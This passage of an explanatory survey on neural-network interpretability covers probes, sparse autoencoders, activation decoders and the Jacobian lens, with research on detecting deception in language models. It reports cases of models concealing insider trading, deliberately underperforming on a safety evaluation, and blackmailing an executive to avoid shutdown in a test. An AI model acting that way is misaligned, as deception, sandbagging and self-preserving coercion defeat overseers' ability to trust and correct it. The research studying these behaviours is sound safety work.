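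This method can remove more than the intended property. If plural nouns tend to appear with certain topics, removing the direction for "plural" may also remove some information about topic. The method can also miss nonlinear information. In the edge example, a linear probe extracts nothing from neurons 1 and 2, so the method would remove nothing, but a later unit could still combine the two neurons to detect the edge. Ivanova and colleagues add that removing a property from an early layer can impair the network even if the network doesn't use that property until several layers later.

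### Do truth and deception probes generalize?

Some researchers hope to use probes to detect when a language model's output differs from what its activations indicate is true. A probe trained on true and false statements may do well on held-out statements of the same kind, but it also has to work on other kinds to be useful as a lie detector.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on simple statements often failed when the statements contained "not". *Truth is Universal* (2024), by Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler, offers a geometrical explanation. For statements on a given topic, the activations are roughly

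x = average + τg + τpq

The value of τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g separates true from false in both kinds of statement, but along the direction q, true and false statements switch sides when they are negated ones.

Suppose g is (1, 0), q is (0, 2) and the average is zero. A probe trained only on ordinary statements might have the weights (1, 2).

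| Statement | Activations | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, ordinary | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, ordinary | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

If a positive score means "true", the first probe classifies every ordinary statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. The second classifies all four correctly. The first probe's training data did not penalize using q, much as Gessell and colleagues' imaginary scans could not distinguish "living" from "small".

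*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, reports a broader test. They trained probes on activations from the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, using simple examples such as contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. Then they tested the probes in more realistic situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

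Given a random deceptive response and a random honest one, the probe scored the deceptive one higher 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the dataset. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The probe generalized much better than the failures with negation would suggest, but the researchers still considered it insufficient for a robust defence.

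Even at these rates, most of a probe's warnings would be false if deception were rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 were deceptive, and a probe caught 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. The results also depend on which kinds of deception researchers test. Later in 2025, *Liars' Bench*, by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, compared lie detectors on a wider range of lies and found that they consistently missed some kinds, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal whether the model had lied.

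### Predicting activations from features

A probe's accuracy does not show how much of a layer's activity a property explains. Suppose a layer has 100 units whose activations vary equally. One unit identifies the speaker perfectly, and the other 99 respond noisily to speech sounds. A probe would identify the speaker more accurately than the sound, yet the speaker would account for only 1% of the variation.

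Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an *encoding probe*, an encoding model like those that neuroscientists fit to voxels. They use regression to predict a layer's activity from several sets of features together, and calculate the unexplained variance:

unexplained variance = squared prediction errors / total squared variation

The result is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for a model no better than always predicting the average. They then refit the model without one set of features. The increase in unexplained variance is how much that set explains beyond the others.

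They applied the method to wav2vec2, a network that processes speech. Ordinary probes identified speakers with up to 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with up to 70.3%, adjusted for how common each label was. But leaving out the speaker's identity increased the unexplained variance less than leaving out the speech sounds did.

The results from the two kinds of probe differed even more after further training. In the top layers of a version trained to identify speakers, the speaker's identity explained nearly all the variation that the model could predict. Speech sounds explained almost none of it, although ordinary probes could still decode them with reasonable accuracy.

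Encoding probes also help separate the effects of correlated features. A word's identity often reveals its grammatical category, so an ordinary probe for grammar might be relying on the words. In both BERT and wav2vec2, leaving the grammatical features out of an encoding probe made its predictions of the network's activity worse, even when the probe still had information about the words. The activity therefore varies with grammar in ways that these word features do not explain.

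Comparisons between different kinds of features need more caution. Shen and colleagues described each word with 100 numbers and the sound with only 25. When they compressed the word features to 25 numbers, the word features' contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. A researcher can therefore make a feature seem more important by describing it with more numbers. Comparing the same features across networks avoids much of this problem.

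A feature that explains more variation is also not necessarily more important to the output. In the 100-unit example, the next layer might use only the unit that identifies the speaker. Encoding probes are observational, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so an intervention is still needed to find out what the network uses.

### When causal tests can match any algorithm

Interventions can also mislead if the experimenter has too much freedom in choosing what to change. Many researchers use a framework called *causal abstraction*, in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm.

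The next word in "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" should be "Juana". One simple algorithm stores only whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. If someone changes the stored value from "second" to "first", the algorithm outputs "Kristi".

To make the matching change in a network, the experimenter runs it on this sentence and on another in which the giver comes first, then copies the part of the second run's activations that supposedly stores the fact into the first run. If the network now predicts "Kristi", it has matched the algorithm on that swap. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network matches the algorithm.

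A fact may be spread over many units, so the experimenter first converts the activations into new coordinates with a reversible function called an *alignment map*, then swaps some of those coordinates and converts the result back. Most studies use a linear map that only rotates the axes, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps the test is trivial. Some map will match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

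1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that a layer's activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can encode what the algorithm would output after each swap. By the third assumption, some pattern of activations produces that output, and the map can make the swap result in that pattern. The map then does the algorithm's computation, as Putnam's mapping did for the rock.

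The experiments suggest that such maps can also be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested several sizes of the language model Pythia on the task with the two names. With a flexible nonlinear map, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on networks with random weights. These untrained networks could not solve the task, so they did not even meet the fifth assumption.

The version with 410 million parameters began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map gave nearly perfect results at every stage, including before that point. A linear map's accuracy roughly followed the network's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained network.

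One reply is that a map should work on new cases. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting. Their learned maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when those sentences contained names absent from training. A map that captured a general mechanism for tracking who gave something to whom should not depend on particular names. Othello-GPT does well by this standard, since Li and colleagues' interventions worked even on boards that no legal game could produce.

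Another reply is to restrict the maps to linear functions, or to penalize complicated maps the way description length penalizes complicated decoders. This prevents the trivial result, but it assumes something about how networks store information, which is often what the researcher wanted to find out. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the linear map's results for Pythia support a linear code, but say they cannot justify this formally.

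*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a philosophical version of the same restriction. It accepts that if nothing limits the translation between networks and algorithms, every network implements every algorithm under minimal conditions. It suggests that restricting which parts of a network can count as carrying the algorithm's variables, perhaps by how natural those parts are, might exclude some contrived cases. Othello-GPT shows that naturalness can be hard to judge in advance, since "black" and "white" also seemed natural.

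Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A linear map can still make the subject's gender appear to control whether the model continues with "is" or "are".

Suppose the extra unit is −3 for "the man" and +3 for "the woman", and another direction in the same layer makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). The map treats the diagonal between the two axes as a single feature. Replacing the man's position along that diagonal with the woman's adds 3 to both of his numbers and gives (0, 2). The verb becomes plural because the difference in the inert unit determined how far the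 swap moved the activation along the direction that controls the verb. This makes gender appear to have caused the change. The researchers found similar false features in real language models, in tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Removing the suspected information can expose this kind of error. Deleting the extra unit leaves the verb the same in every sentence, so the model was not using that unit to choose between "is" and "are". In a real model, the direction for gender may have other effects, such as on the choice between "he" and "she", so the experimenter has to check the particular behaviour the feature is supposed to control.

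## Decoding a network without a chosen list of concepts

A probe can find only properties that a researcher thought to label. The Othello board, for example, seemed to lack a simple format until someone tried the labels "mine" and "yours". Sparse autoencoders instead learn a set of directions from unlabelled activations, and other decoders turn activations into words or whole sentences. With either method, someone still has to check whether the output describes the network or only the text that the network was processing.

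### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation patterns from a few components at a time:

x ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_m d_m

Here x is the activation pattern and b is a constant pattern. Each d is a direction in the layer's activation space, and each c is the amount of that direction in x. A layer with 10,000 units may get millions of directions, but nearly all the amounts are zero for any one pattern. Researchers usually call the directions "features" even before they know whether any of them corresponds to a property of the input.

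The autoencoder calculates the amounts as weighted sums of the activations and replaces any negative result with zero. In a common version, training adjusts the weights and directions to make this total as small as possible:

squared error of the reconstruction + β × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m)

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstructions, and the sum of the amounts pushes most amounts to zero. The number β sets the balance between the two. All the directions have the same length, because training could otherwise lower this sum by making the directions longer and the amounts smaller.

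Suppose a layer has two units, b is zero, and there are three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the pattern (1.2, 1.6) exactly from 1.2 of d₁ and 1.6 of d₂, or from 2 of d₃ alone. Using d₃ has the smaller penalty, because the amounts add up to 2 instead of 2.8. If d₁ corresponds to "red" and d₂ to "square", then d₃ corresponds to a mixture of the two. So if red squares are common, training favours a separate direction for them. This is true even if later layers only ever use colour and shape separately, because the formula doesn't measure what later layers do.

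Researchers label the directions after finding them. For each one, they collect the passages of text that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model writes a short description of what those passages have in common. To score the description, researchers test how well a language model can use it to predict which new passages will activate the direction.

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) reports that their largest autoencoder had 34 million directions, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable. One direction responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept writing about the bridge. Others responded to Rwanda or to the chemist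 Rosalind Franklin, although nobody had trained a probe for either.

There are reasons to be cautious about the labels. The bridge direction also responds to other bridges, and Claude itself did much of the labelling. Another direction, labelled "sycophancy", is active when the model's output flatters the user. Chalmers points out that a system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery, so the label may describe the model's behaviour but not anything it represents. Barez and colleagues also list technical failures, including directions that duplicate one another and directions that change when training starts from different random numbers.

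### Good labels for a random network

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) tested how much we can conclude from a high score for the labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes and on versions of those models with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. In many settings, the directions from the random models got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models, and the reconstructions were about as accurate.

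A random network still responds to its input. The word "bridge" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and random layers can scramble this list and still leave it distinct from the lists for other words. An autoencoder can therefore learn a direction for "bridge", and the label "the word *bridge*" will accurately predict when that direction is active, although the regularity it describes comes from the text.

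Heap and colleagues recommend repeating such tests on random networks and measuring whether directions respond to anything more abstract than particular words. The directions in trained networks may still be meaningful, but the score cannot distinguish something the network learned from something already present in its input, much as a probe's accuracy on control tasks can come from memorizing words. Amplifying the Golden Gate direction is better evidence because it changed the output as expected from the direction's label.

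Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders help detect properties a researcher already has in mind. On 113 datasets, they compared ordinary probes with probes that used the autoencoder's amounts in place of the activations. The amounts add no information to the activations, but they could make the existing information easier to extract, as neuron 3 did in the edge example. The researchers therefore looked at conditions where this should help, such as few training examples, many wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data.

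The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance. They also seemed useful for noticing mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but the researchers later got similar results with simpler methods.

Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) respond to such negative results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, arguing that autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows what to look for. This is a fair defence, since Kantamneni and colleagues started their comparison with labelled examples, which removed the main disadvantage of ordinary probes. But an unexpected direction found by an autoencoder is only a hypothesis about the network. To confirm it, a researcher has to choose a label for the direction and test it, which raises the same problems as any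 other probe.

### Decoders that answer in sentences

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024. It trains a language model to answer questions in ordinary sentences about the activations of another model, called the target. Training works roughly like this:

1. The target processes a prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate followed by a question about the weather. The researchers save the activations from one of its layers.
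2. A language model writes questions and answers about the prompt, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate."
3. The decoder, often a copy of the target, receives the question. At certain positions, the researchers replace the decoder's own activations with the saved ones.
4. Training adjusts the decoder's weights to make the correct answer more probable, and leaves the target unchanged.

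A decoder trained on enough examples can answer questions that were not in its training data. Adam Karvonen and colleagues developed this idea in December 2025 with *activation oracles*, which are trained on a wider range of tasks. These include answering questions about instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words around the passage that the activations came from. The wider training consistently improved the oracles' performance on new kinds of question.

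A 2026 successor, the natural-language autoencoder, does not need questions and answers. One model turns an activation pattern into text, and another tries to rebuild the pattern from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the pattern. Individual sentences can still be false, because an invented detail may make little difference to the reconstruction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) warns that decoders that write free text may make claims with no basis in the activations.

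### Could the decoder have answered from the text?

A decoder that writes sentences, like a brain decoder with a strong prior, can produce a convincing answer that depends little on the activations. Suppose a target network processes the words "Marie Curie grew up in", and the decoder answers "Poland" when asked about the country. The activations may have conveyed only the name, and the decoder may have added the country from its own training. In that case, the answer is not evidence of what the target has learned about Curie.

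*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests this by giving the decoder the original text without the target's activations. The decoder should do worse if the question depends on information inside the target. On some tasks from earlier evaluations, activation descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the decoder could get from the text. In further experiments, when the decoder's knowledge differed from the target's, the descriptions often reflected the decoder's. The paper also describes training one model, Ministral, to describe activations from another, Llama 3, and concludes that describing an unrelated model needs more work.

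A fairer test is to question the decoder about something that the target has learned but that neither the text nor the decoder contains. Karvonen and colleagues used targets that had learned new biographical facts or harmful tendencies through extra training. The oracles could recover some of this information even though it was not in the text and they had not been trained on activations from any model with such extra training. At least some of their answers must therefore have come from the activations. A single surprising answer about an unfamiliar model may not have come from the activations, so anyone who gets one should first check what the decoder would answer from the text alone.

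### Concepts a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues, who studied Anthropic's Claude models, use the model's own vocabulary instead of a list of concepts chosen by researchers. In a language model's last layer, a fixed table of weights, W_U, turns the activations into a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers' method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates similar scores from earlier layers.

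A tiny change to the activations in an early layer spreads through the later layers and slightly changes the last one. A table of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes how each number in the last layer responds to each number in the early layer. Gurnee and colleagues calculate this table for the current position in the text and for later positions, and average the results over 1,000 prompts:

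J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

token scores = W_U × J × h

The list h contains the activations in the layer under study, and h_final contains those in the last layer. The full method also rescales the activations before multiplying by W_U. A high score for "spider" means that, across many contexts, activity like this makes the model more likely to produce "spider" now or later. Averaging over contexts separates this general tendency from the activity's effect in any one sentence.

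The lens can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and its response did not mention the results. At one position in that text, the highest-scoring tokens included "fake", "fraud" and "injection", as in "prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who relabelled the Othello board, writes in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that he would not have thought of this explanation on first reading.

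Gurnee and colleagues test whether the model uses these concepts by swapping one for another. Each token has its own direction in the layer. They measure how much of the direction for "spider" the activations contain, replace it with the direction for "ant", and leave everything else unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally continues with "8", but after the swap it continues with "6". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the output. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

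Swapping the intermediate concept (the animal) took effect in earlier layers of the network than swapping the answer (the number). This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

The same piece of information does not always affect the output this way. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

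| Task | Output without the swap | Output with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into the passage | Yes | Yes |

The model must have had information about the language in all four tasks, but only the first two relied on these directions. The pattern held across eight passages. A similar experiment used the number of characters in a line. When the model only had to continue a text with regular line breaks, numbers did not appear among the top tokens, and swapping them did not move the breaks. When the prompt asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model can use information that is not in the format it uses to produce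 reports, and a question can cause the information to be put in that format.

This format accounts for little of the total activity. When Gurnee and colleagues split the activity for a concept into a part made of token directions and a remainder, the token part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping the token part between concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. As with Shen and colleagues' encoding probes, how much activity something explains is a poor guide to how much it affects the output.

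The effect on reports follows partly from the method, since the lens selects directions by their influence on output tokens. The effect on intermediate steps such as "spider" is more informative, and a removal test also supports it. Removing the strongest token directions in enough layers cut accuracy on the two-step questions to near zero but barely changed performance on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a text.

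The effect of removing directions can be harder to interpret when the model writes long responses. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model may have lost an unspoken assessment that influenced its choice. But Nanda warns that removing the directions may only have stopped it from writing those words, which would affect the rest of its response.

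The finding does not seem to be specific to Claude, though its details may be. Nanda's team repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, and he says the core claims held up. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports. Tests with several languages worked, but tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was less capable or the team made mistakes. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer directly worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those questions did not provide clear evidence of an intermediate step.

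A model that can report an intermediate result may still be unable to report how it got there. Dehaene and Naccache note that in earlier work by the same research group, a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with its actual method. The lens has a related limit. It lists single tokens, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can appear together with no indication of how they are connected. Nanda expects sparse autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones, but their output is also a list.

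### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Chalmers argues that a list of concepts is not enough to understand what an AI system is doing. If "Paris" is active, the system may be representing that a train has arrived in Paris, that it has not, or that it should. He calls for *propositional interpretability*, which would identify the system's attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the train is in Paris".

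| What has to be decoded | Cases it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Concepts | A text about Paris and a text about Rome |
| How the concepts combine | "Anna left Paris for Rome" and "Anna left Rome for Paris" |
| The attitude | Believing that Anna is in Paris, supposing it for the sake of argument, and wanting it |
| The strength of the attitude | Being 95% sure that she is in Paris and being 30% sure |

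Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a continuous record of a system's most important attitudes. Such a log might include entries for the system's goal of winning a chess game and the 80% probability it assigns to a particular move leading to a win. A log based on activations would cover only attitudes active at the time. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and he suggests that a network stores such inactive beliefs in its weights.

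Chalmers describes a method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that combines concepts into statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". One probe finds names in the activations and another finds countries. A third finds which name goes with which country, using a part of the activation space where the patterns for connected concepts have similar values. The researchers still had to choose names, countries and residence in advance. Chalmers suggests combining methods like this with sparse autoencoders, which would supply a more open-ended set of concepts.

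Attitudes such as beliefs and goals are harder to decode. Researchers usually train a probe for belief on statements labeled true or false, but a system's beliefs may be wrong. If a model consistently treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, a probe that tracks the model's beliefs should classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, yet the researcher's label would count this as an error. For goals, it is unclear where the labels would even come from, because the state of the world does not show what a system wants.

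Chalmers traces this difficulty to two common ideas about what gives a state its content. According to the first, based on information, a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present, while according to the second, based on use, it must lead to further processing and behaviour directed at cats. Probing relies mainly on information, because researchers train a probe by comparing activations with known facts about the input. They usually consider use only afterwards, when they change the activations to check what the probe found. This order works reasonably well for a board position in Othello, but less well for a desire, which depends much more on what the system does.

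Looking only at how a network uses its activity also causes problems. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues found activity in GPT-J that helped the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". By editing the relevant layer, they made it answer "Rome" and give travel advice to match. But according to Chalmers, the edited model still failed to answer "the Eiffel Tower" when the prompt described a tower in Rome and asked for its name. We would expect a person who believed the tower was in Rome to make the connection in both directions, so the edit may not have changed a belief.

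Some philosophers would object that language models have no minds and therefore no beliefs or desires to decode. Chalmers avoids this dispute by allowing simpler counterparts of beliefs and desires that do not require a mind. A thermostat, for example, can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. In this broad sense, Othello-GPT has an attitude to the proposition that a disc is on a given square, and interventions on its internal representation of the board support this.

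Decoders that write sentences can produce claims such as "the model wants to go to Paris", but the decoder may use the word "wants" only because of its training. On a standard account of desire, which Chalmers uses, a system wants an outcome, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. So evidence of a desire has to cover both beliefs and actions. If a travel agent program books a flight to Paris, its goal might be to reach Paris, or to reach Versailles using Paris as the nearest place with an airport. A researcher could test this by changing the program's internal record of which airport is nearest to Versailles. If the program then books a flight to the newly recorded airport, reaching Paris was not the goal.
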